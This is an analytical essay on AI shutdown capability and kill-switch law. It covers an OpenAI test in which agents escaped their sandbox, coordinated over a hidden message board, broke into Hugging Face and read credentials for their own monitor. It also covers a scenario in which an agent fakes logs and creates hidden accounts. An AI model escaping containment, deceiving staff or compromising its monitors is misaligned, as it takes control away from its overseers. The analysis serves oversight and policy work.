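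A common scale for rating jailbreaks could make milder responses possible. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a technique on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could match what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, the researchers' technique would score low on the first measure. The draft is less detailed on when to switch a model off. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promises only to begin deploying "preliminary mitigations" immediately. The companies that would have to stop selling a model are also writing the scale, so governments would need to check the scores themselves.

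### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had plenty of evidence and full control of the computers when its agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI had switched off many of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

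The test agents were supposed to work separately and without open access to the internet. They found ways around both restrictions and left one another messages on a shared internal service. OpenAI's technical report contains most of the known facts about how its staff responded.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Did not set off a response that stopped the activity |
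| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the board | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | The shared service had crashed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | Opened a security incident, took the service offline, revoked credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | The known weaknesses appeared to be closed | Restarted the tests |
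| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC | Began stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC |
| 20 and 21 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Told Hugging Face, blocked the test completely and announced OpenAI's involvement |

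The main breach lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Nobody at OpenAI stopped the agents, because nobody there knew about the breach. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and had begun replacing stolen credentials before OpenAI told it who was responsible. OpenAI learned of its part about a week after the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

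Even after the alert on 19 July, responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. During that time, agents broke further into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its monitoring tool. A monitor is a much weaker independent safeguard if the agents it watches can get its credentials. If responders had waited until the next morning, they might have had to question whether their alarms still worked.

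Reaching every copy took even longer. On 23 July, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked away the weights. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and use of the model itself and of models derived from it. On 29 July, ten days after the runs began to stop, it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been handling little traffic. It took this long even though OpenAI owned the model and had no customers using it. A shutdown capability therefore needs an inventory of running copies, and OpenAI evidently didn't have a complete one.

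### Why nobody stopped the tests sooner

Three explanations fit parts of this timeline. OpenAI's staff may have come to accept rule-breaking by agents as normal (normalization of deviance). The people who saw the warnings may have been cut off from the people who could act (Vaughan's structural secrecy). Or staff may have failed to recognise an unfamiliar problem.

Normalization of deviance best fits the decision of 27 June. Responders investigated a real violation, judged it tolerable and let the test continue, much as NASA's engineers did with the early O-ring damage. The responders had reason to find the behaviour familiar, since OpenAI calls cheating by models a long-standing problem and finds some of it in all current frontier models. Breaking into software is also the assigned task in ExploitGym, so an alert about an agent breaking into something could easily look like the test working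 as planned.

But one tolerated violation doesn't establish a pattern. NASA accepted O-ring damage repeatedly over four years and justified it in writing, while these events took less than two months. OpenAI's staff also didn't accept what they found on 5 July, since they took a shared service offline and rebuilt it. Earlier in the year, the company had paused another internal model because it got round its restrictions, which suggests that the company didn't regard such behaviour as harmless. To show normalization, an investigator would need evidence that staff had let similar alerts pass before and cited their harmless outcomes as a reason to continue.

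The evidence for structural secrecy is more direct. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to the leaders responsible" for the response on 5 July. Yet a team had seen the board in May, and on-call responders had traced an alert to it on 27 June. Without this information, the leaders treated a coordinated effort by many agents as a security fault in one service. Their rebuild wiped the board as a side effect, but the agents had made another by 8 July.

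However, poor communication can't explain the June decision, because the responders who advised against stopping already knew about the board. That explanation is also convenient for a company, since it suggests that senior people would have acted if they had known. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings.

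A failure to recognise the problem could explain almost every step, including the restart on 7 July. OpenAI's responders closed the weakness they had found, removed exposed credentials and told the software's maker about the flaw. This is good practice after an ordinary intrusion, but it was inadequate here because hundreds of capable agents would resume the same nearly impossible tasks the next day, with the same reasons to look for another way out. OpenAI admits it hadn't yet understood what the message board and the internet access meant for containing its models.

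The problem seems to have been new, at least at this scale. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and some 700 joined the attack. One of the outside investigators called it "an absolutely wild incident" on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and began the article with what was surprising about it. If specialists in AI misbehaviour were surprised after the event, it would be unfair to expect an on-call engineer to have predicted it in June.

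These explanations are compatible. Failure to recognise the problem probably explains most of the June decision, and broken communication made the July restart more likely. Normalization is possible but unproven. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. With better communication, leaders would have known about the board in July, but the June decision might have been the same, because the people who had the facts didn't think they were serious enough. A rule requiring a pause whenever an agent left its permitted environment would have helped in both cases, because nobody would have had to guess what the agent might do next.

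### Allowing for hindsight

OpenAI has admitted that the warnings were sufficient. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a shorter account published the same day, 26 August, it wrote that they "should have", which, unlike the first wording, is an admission that somebody made a mistake.

Even this admission was made in hindsight. The alert of 27 June stands out now because a breach followed two weeks later, but outsiders don't know how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff received that month. If there were hundreds, and all the others were harmless, the decision to continue was less careless than it looks. Representative Greg Casar has asked OpenAI how many times in the past year an internal model acted outside its authorised limits. The answer would help show how unusual the June alert was, and whether staff had got used to such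 alerts.

A fairer way to judge the advice of 27 June is by how much a pause would have disrupted, because staff knew that at the time. Pausing an internal evaluation delays some research but affects no customers. Even if only one such alert in 200 leads to a breach, pausing every time is worthwhile if a breach does more than 200 times as much harm as an interrupted test. That seems likely when the agents are skilled at hacking and running without their usual safeguards. By this standard, the advice was wrong even if the responders had good reason to think a breach was improbable.

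The restart of 7 July looks worse, because staff resumed the tests within two days of finding that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service. They could show that they had closed one route, but not that the agents would stay contained. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again. A rule requiring positive evidence of containment before a restart would probably have delayed the tests, even if no one had foreseen an attack on Hugging Face.

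OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This may be true, but the company used the investigation's findings to improve the monitor on these kinds of behaviour, so it should be good at recognising this incident. Its performance on a new kind of misbehaviour would be much better evidence of how well it works.

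### The training pause and the 30-minute rule

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the pause on 18 August and said that the company's largest planned training run remained on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time the company had paused part of its development over safety.

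The pause had another cause besides the incident. On 7 August OpenAI had determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework, which requires safeguards during development. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, however, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the pause came after the Hugging Face incident and served to harden the training infrastructure. The pause is modest evidence that a written threshold can slow a lab down, but nobody can tell whether the threshold would have been enough without an embarrassing breach the month before.

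OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place, and was still holding back some smaller experiments in September. The company itself had set the requirements and judged that it had met them. The restart was still an improvement on 7 July, because OpenAI resumed work one part at a time and under conditions it had described in public.

The most useful reform is OpenAI's new alarm system. Its monitors examine the models' reasoning and actions, and the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts page safety, security and research staff at any hour. Unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

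This reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers couldn't meet. Under the rule, uncertainty leads to a pause, and the people who want to continue have to produce the evidence. If OpenAI had applied it to the 12:03 alert on 19 July, the deadline would have been 12:33, more than two hours before the timeline records agents reading the 956 secrets. On 27 June responders had established that the activity was real, so they couldn't have dismissed the alert as false. But the rule helps only if the system classes an alert as severe, and a tool that had never processed anything like the message board might have graded the alert lower.

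The rule also depends on people following it when it is inconvenient. Suppose the monitors raise 20 severe alerts a month, of which 19 are false, and staff can disprove ten of those in time. They would have to pause work ten times a month, nine times unnecessarily. Researchers would soon ask for a longer deadline or a narrower definition of "severe", and each request might sound reasonable. OpenAI estimates that monitoring already uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored, which adds to the pressure. The company could resist that pressure by publishing how often staff overrode the rule or let a deadline pass without pausing work.

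OpenAI has also promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Restart authority deserves as much attention as the power to stop, because OpenAI had already halted the tests once before they led to the breach. The company is building tools to halt all work of a given type across its systems, which would address July's slow search for remaining copies. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if the people paged don't answer.

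Its eventual aim is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. By September OpenAI was preparing to put monitors on Astra that could automatically stop potentially unauthorised activity, although users of ChatGPT and its coding tool might then be able to review the action and continue. Automatic stops are useful for agents that can take over a server before a human finishes reading the alert. The stops also need protection from those agents, because an agent that could steal the monitoring tool's credentials might try to interfere with the shutdown system too.

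### What OpenAI has not released

Nearly everything known about the staff's decisions comes from OpenAI. The company invited outside investigators, who spent a total of six days at its offices, but their task was to study the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers 26 June to 13 July, so it doesn't include the warnings in May or the slow response on 19 July.

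In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the company's answers insufficient and complained that it had not released the agents' logs. Casar objected that hand-picked investigators with supervised access were no substitute for public release. The letter also listed questions that OpenAI had left unanswered, including how it had classified the models under its own framework before the test and whether, as reported, monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. Casar wanted full answers by 15 September.

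Some of the logs could be dangerous to publish because they contain working attack methods and other people's credentials. That is a good reason to redact them or show them to investigators privately, but not to withhold who decided to continue on 27 June and why. METR, which employs two of the outside investigators, has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would need complete transcripts and interviews with staff. The Rogers Commission could question managers under oath, and much of what is known about Challenger's last launch review comes from their testimony.

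Other officials have more power than Casar to demand answers. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August, and other states asked the company to preserve its documents, Axios reports. Members of Congress were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

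### The same five requirements in both cases

Anthropic's models could be shut off in June, but the people involved disagreed about the reason for doing so. OpenAI had good reasons to stop its tests in June and July, but nobody who would have acted on those reasons learned of them. The table compares the two cases on the five things release decisions would have to provide to replace a shutdown capability.

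| Requirement | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's research model |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Less than five hours from the order | Five and a half hours from the last alert, but 22 days from the alert of 27 June |
| Coverage | All customers, though probably not the copies used for testing | One test at first, then the whole model family over ten days |
| Authority | The government could act without Anthropic's consent, on disputed legal grounds | On-call staff advised against stopping, and OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who decides |
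| Independence | Amazon found the fault and the government gave the order | OpenAI judged its own alerts, and agents obtained credentials for its monitoring tool |
| Stopping harm under way | No confirmed harm to stop | The attack on Hugging Face was already over |

The government was not fully independent of Anthropic in June. US officials had worked with the company to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so they were partly reversing a judgement they had helped to inform. They were still much freer to act than Anthropic, which had just launched the product, disagreed that it was dangerous, and would have kept it online if the decision had been its alone.

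In July, no government agency could have ordered OpenAI to stop an internal test that the agency didn't know about, and OpenAI's own leaders lacked important facts. A power like the one Commerce used would need to come with a duty on labs to report escapes from test environments within hours. That duty would also have helped Hugging Face, because a warning on 5 July would have given it six days to look for weaknesses.

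Better release decisions would have helped little in either case, because customers were already using Fable 5 and OpenAI never planned to release the research model. The attack began during a capability test, the kind of test labs use to decide whether a model is safe to release. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. A lab has to run a dangerous model to find out how dangerous it is, so even a lab that never made a bad release decision would need a way to stop its own tests.

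## Who could switch a frontier model off, and how

In July 2026 OpenAI took ten days to stop every version of one model family on computers it controlled. Stopping a model that other companies also run would be harder, because a cloud provider, a data centre operator and an internet carrier might each control part of what keeps it running. Axios reports that companies are experimenting with layers of defence that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the computing resources they need, whereas President Trump has imagined stopping a dangerous robot with "a little gear".

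### Several switches with different owners

Refineries and chemical plants have emergency systems that halt a process when instruments detect hazardous conditions. In *AI Kill Switches*, an article for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) ask what the AI equivalent would be. They find possible stops at many levels, from the chips and buildings that run a model to the networks and software through which it acts. They call whoever technically controls a stop its "intervention owner", who may not be the company that developed the model.

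A stop at any level can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. If a criminal is using a commercial model, the lab can restrict that customer's access, or someone can block the harness, the software that lets the model use tools, and other customers may not notice. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader stops at once, which several owners would have to coordinate.

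Before giving an order, someone has to work out where the activity is coming from, what measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI couldn't have answered even the first question, because it didn't know that its agents were responsible. A lab can prepare some of the other answers by keeping a list of contacts and practising with them.

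A lab's release decisions determine how many companies must act to switch its model off. Suppose outside companies host the model, and each has a 95 per cent chance of switching off its copies within an hour of the lab's request. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them act in time is 77 per cent with five hosts and 60 per cent with ten. Each new hosting agreement lowers the chance by at most five percentage points, so each could look acceptable when the lab signs it. A series of small release decisions can therefore leave the lab without a reliable way to shut the model down. A lab could slow this decline by accepting only hosts that have passed a shutdown drill and by limiting the number of hosts.

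### Cutting the power

One way to shut down a frontier model would be to cut off its electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that if US officials decided tomorrow that an AI system had escaped control, neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully cut its power fast enough.

The paper treats a power cut as the last of six responses, because it is the least precise and the most costly.

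| Response | Who would have to act | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | The developer or the company running the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that no human knows about |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
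| Shut down the facility | The data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data centre operator | They miss one connection, or the legal powers prove unsuitable |
| Cut the grid supply | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

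Colgan and colleagues chose a scenario less extreme than a threat to civilisation, because officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in an emergency of that kind. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model's private weights, trains the model further for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks, the resulting agent gets into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates extra credentials under the firm's verified billing arrangements, extracts payments that it calls consulting fees, and gives the firm false logs so that nothing looks wrong.

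The model's developer can't stop the agent, because its licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the finished agent or the hardware. The developer gave up this ability when it agreed to the licence, and could have kept it by hosting the model itself or requiring a remote stop.

Colgan and colleagues identify five failure modes for a power shutdown, including the difficulty of finding the agent, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. Finding the agent is hard because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible. Backup power has already kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. If a utility could cut the supply only to a whole district, the neighbours might lose power while the agent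 kept working.

If the companies involved won't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route is through the courts, with cutting grid power as a weak fallback. A judge could order a reluctant data centre operator to switch off the servers, and the operator could cut power from the generators as well as the grid. But getting an order takes time, and the agent in the scenario adapts faster than the people defending against it.

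The earlier responses in the table might also fail together. A developer may be unwilling to act, unable to act, or compromised, or people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. These would usually be separate problems, but a capable AI could cause all of them by deceiving staff, falsifying the monitoring and taking over the computers that would carry out a shutdown. This would be a common-cause failure, with the AI itself as the cause. Most of this is still hypothetical, although agents in tests have already got round monitoring and obtained credentials.

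A power cut would help only if officials knew where the hardware was and the agent could not re-establish itself elsewhere before they could act. Colgan and colleagues also criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The main US proposal, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 9917, covers some of the technical means. It would have the Secretary of Homeland Security write rules for large AI companies through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. A company would be covered if it offered such systems to third parties through an API, a hosted service or something similar, and if it and its affiliates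 had earned at least $500 million from them in the previous calendar year.

The revenue test uses the previous year's revenue, so a lab that launched its first product in January and earned $5 billion by December would not be covered until the following year. A company that only published its weights might also be exempt, because a download is not obviously similar to a hosted service. The Secretary could close these gaps when updating the definitions of covered companies and technology, which the bill requires within 90 days of enactment and every year after.

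A covered company would have to be able to take four actions:

1. Stop the model producing answers (inference).
2. End users' access to the model.
3. Suspend an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as risky.
4. Shut down the technology.

The text doesn't define "shut down", so it is unclear what the fourth action adds to the first. The term presumably doesn't mean destroying the model, since a company under an emergency order would have to preserve the weights.

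Under the bill, the Secretary must also consider requiring a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". Companies with evidence of a credible risk would match their response to its severity and immediacy. The measures include slowing the model down, reducing its computing power, disabling one of its abilities, suspending it, and moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, the principle is "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". The bill therefore combines smaller corrections with shutdown, and a company couldn't comply by offering only the smaller ones. However, the Secretary only has to consider the graduated framework, whereas the four actions are mandatory.

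The text doesn't require a company to test its switch. A technical defect would not count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it, so a company might learn during an emergency that its switch didn't work and still avoid a penalty. CISA would have to publish standards for shutting systems down, but these would be voluntary and due 90 days after the binding rules. An annual drill with an outside observer would be a useful addition.

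### When officials could order a stop

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds of covered incident under the bill, and all must happen outside structured testing:

- The technology sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
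- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Officials could therefore act before anyone died, but not on a prediction of danger alone. The fourth kind of incident is very broad if read literally. A coding agent that cheats on a customer's task is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, and cheating is common. Companies might have to report such incidents constantly, and the Secretary might nearly always have grounds for an order. The order would still have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, which should rule out shutting down a popular model for cheating on a spreadsheet task.

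A person misusing an obedient model fits none of the four descriptions well. The June order against Fable 5 concerned a jailbreak, so it might not have been possible under H.R. 9917. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it. The bill would provide a procedure for AI that misbehaves, but would leave most of the uncertainty in place for AI that people misuse.

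A company that received an order would have to carry it out, tell users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or other evidence, and would also have to send Congress a report. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

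Keeping the order in force during an appeal makes sense because a dangerous model could cause harm before the appeal is decided. But the first appeal would go to the official who gave the order, and the bill sets no deadline for the court. A mistaken shutdown could easily last longer than the two and a half weeks that Fable 5 was offline.

The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The higher figure is about 15 times daily revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, but only about 15 per cent of daily revenue for one that earns $50 billion, so the larger company could find it cheaper to disobey than to go offline. The Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene, which might threaten the largest labs more than the fine.

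### Whether the bill would have covered OpenAI's test

Lieu and a Republican colleague, Nathaniel Moran, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. But the attack began during an internal evaluation, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes structured testing and focuses on systems offered to third parties, two limits that could leave such an incident out.

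The testing exclusion is probably the bigger obstacle. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment, so officials could argue that the exclusion ended when OpenAI's agents reached the internet. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, and OpenAI could reply that its agents were still trying to complete a test. Officials might win this argument, but they would have to act before a court ruled on it.

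The bill's third-party limit may not exempt internal models, because it appears in the definition of a covered company. OpenAI would presumably qualify through its commercial products, and would then have to maintain a switch for "a covered technology of such covered entity". An AI system counts as covered technology if enough computing power went into developing it, whether or not outsiders can use it, so on this reading OpenAI would need a switch for expensive internal models too. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill more narrowly, as covering only systems that a company offers to others. The Secretary could settle this question in the yearly update, but only Congress could change the testing exclusion, because the bill doesn't let the Secretary redefine a covered incident.

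Even if the incident had counted, the report would have come too late. Companies would have 15 days after learning of an incident to tell the Secretary. If the period had started with the alert of 27 June, OpenAI's report would have been due on 12 July, the second day of the main breach. If it had started on 5 July, when responders found that someone had taken control of an internal service, the report would have been due on 20 July, a week after the breach ended.

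The exclusion serves a purpose, because testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour and a lab that had to report every instance might test less. Congress could keep the exclusion for behaviour that stays inside the test environment and drop it once a model gets out. It could also explicitly cover internal models and require a short initial report within hours.

At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress begins in January. If that fails, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, but Lieu will then be part of the leadership that sets the House's agenda.

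### California, the European Union and Britain

Governor Gavin Newsom of California issued an executive order on AI on 18 September 2026. According to *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models* (Chen, 2026), the order calls for a panel of experts to develop new safety measures. This starts a design process, so California can't yet use the order to make a lab stop anything.

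Congress could also limit what the state does next. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill on AI oversight, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors published a summary of a softer version that would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal rules. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed.

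Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the formal power to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the EU market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). The public does not know whether the Commission has used this power, because the EU's AI Office publishes nothing about it.

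This power would meet the requirement of independent authority better than a switch that only the lab controls. But it covers only the EU market, so a model withdrawn there could keep running in the United States and attack a European company over the internet. The Next Web adds that it is unsettled whether the EU's duty to report serious incidents covered the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never put the main model on the market. European and American lawmakers have therefore left similar gaps in their rules for models that labs use internally.

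In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel worked with a campaign group on an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order UK data centres to shut down as a last resort during an AI emergency, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. More than ten MPs from several parties supported the amendment. Sobel presented a separate bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI. The government declined to back the ban but left open narrower national security measures, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

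It also rejected calls for a kill switch. Hale (2026) reported this for TechRadar under a headline quoting the argument that Britain would still be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US". The objection has some force, because closing British data centres could stop a dangerous agent running in them but not one running in Virginia. Closing them could also take down hospital and bank systems in the same buildings. However, the argument that the danger could still come from abroad would lead every country to wait for the others, and a local switch would still help when the agent is on identifiable hardware, as in the Brown scenario.

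Britain also had no say when the US government took Fable 5 away from British users. An ITPro article argues that a kill switch solves only half the problem, because British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. A domestic switch would not reduce that dependence, and would only partly help Britain stop a dangerous foreign model.

### Who should decide, and on what evidence

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when this would be justified. H.R. 9917 partly answers each question but is least complete on the evidence required. The Secretary must determine that an incident has occurred, but the bill doesn't specify how certain the Secretary must be or what the company must be shown before its product goes offline.

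Officials could shut a model down needlessly or fail to stop a dangerous one. Suppose they receive 20 serious warnings a year and one is real. Each day of shutdown does one unit of harm by disrupting society, and the real danger would do 100 units if nobody stopped it. Stopping for two days after every warning does 40 units of harm, which is worthwhile if two days is long enough to identify the real danger. Stopping for two weeks every time does 280 units, which is worse than doing nothing. Weak evidence can therefore justify a short stop, but officials should need much better evidence to extend it.

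A shutdown may cause much more disruption than this example assumes if power grids or hospitals have come to depend on the model. The Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but the bill requires emergency orders to be proportionate only to the incident and doesn't mention the damage a shutdown might do. An op-ed in the Washington Examiner, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), opposes the bill. It begins with an AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. A legal duty to have a switch might be useless in that case.

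A switch would also give every large lab a system built to take its services offline, which an attacker could use if they gained control of it. This risk is a stronger reason to protect the switch with separate credentials and require backups for essential services than to have no switch, because labs already have controls that an attacker could misuse.

Officials might also use the power to punish a company. Earlier in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its model for mass surveillance (Batt, 2026, *The Problem with AI in War is Much Bigger Than Anthropic's Fight*). TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* reports that a federal judge found the Pentagon's action was probably unlawful retaliation against the company's speech. The case shows that the danger of political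 use is real and that courts can provide some protection. It isn't evidence that the June order was also retaliation, since that order followed a warning from Amazon.

Leaving the shutdown decision to labs has a drawback, because they lose money when they stop a model. xAI's slow response to Grok's harmful images is an example. Lieu's office answers the general objection to government control by comparing a shutdown to a product recall, since regulators already order contaminated food and hazardous goods off the market. But food inspectors can usually test the product and publish the result, whereas the evidence against an AI model may be secret or dangerous to publish. The comparison would be stronger if an outside body could examine that evidence privately.

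Requiring different people to start a stop and to extend it could reduce both mistakes and political use. A lab's duty officer, an independent evaluator and a designated official could each order a stop of up to 48 hours on reasonable suspicion. Extending it would require a judge, or a panel with security clearance, to find that the evidence justified the disruption. A false alarm would then be much less disruptive, and an official with a grudge could do less damage. The same panel could decide whether it was safe to restart, since neither the lab nor the official who ordered the stop is likely to be impartial.

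### A wait before a model helps build the next one

In a November 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law for frontier labs that would act earlier than a kill switch. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, would also make labs wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

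Amodei's plan would add a capability gate on internal use, which ordinary release decisions don't restrict. A lab can now withhold a model from the public while its own engineers use it to write code and design experiments for its successor. A hidden fault in the model could affect the successor before anyone noticed. Under the plan, testers would have two or three months to look for such faults before engineers used the model this way.

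If the wait applies only to models "much stronger" than the one before, a lab could avoid it by making each model only slightly stronger than its predecessor. A better rule would compare each model with the last one that completed the wait.

The wait would also be only as useful as the testing done during it. OpenAI's staff first saw its agents using a forbidden message board 46 days before the main breach of Hugging Face, so both events could have happened during a 60-day wait. The wait wouldn't have prevented the breach, because the agents escaped from a test, and the lab would still be running tests during the wait. An outside evaluator might have recognised the warning in May, when OpenAI's staff did not act on it. But an evaluator without the power to pause the test could only have objected, as Thiokol's engineers did.

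The power to block training is closer to a shutdown capability, especially if the government can use it to halt a run already under way. It wouldn't stop finished models already in use. Amodei's plan would therefore complement H.R. 9917, which mostly concerns models on the market, but someone would also need clear authority to stop a dangerous internal test.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was trying to shape the law for its own benefit. His criticism has some basis. If outside testing and risk assessments cost every lab $50 million a year, a lab with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 10% of it on them, while a lab with $50 billion would spend 0.1%. Newer competitors would find it much harder to keep up.

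However, the wait would probably set back the labs with the strongest models most, including Anthropic, because it would delay the research they hope will keep them ahead. Congress could reduce large companies' advantage by funding the tests with a levy on revenue and letting a public body choose the evaluators. The wait and the power to block training would remain, but Anthropic would have less influence over how they worked.
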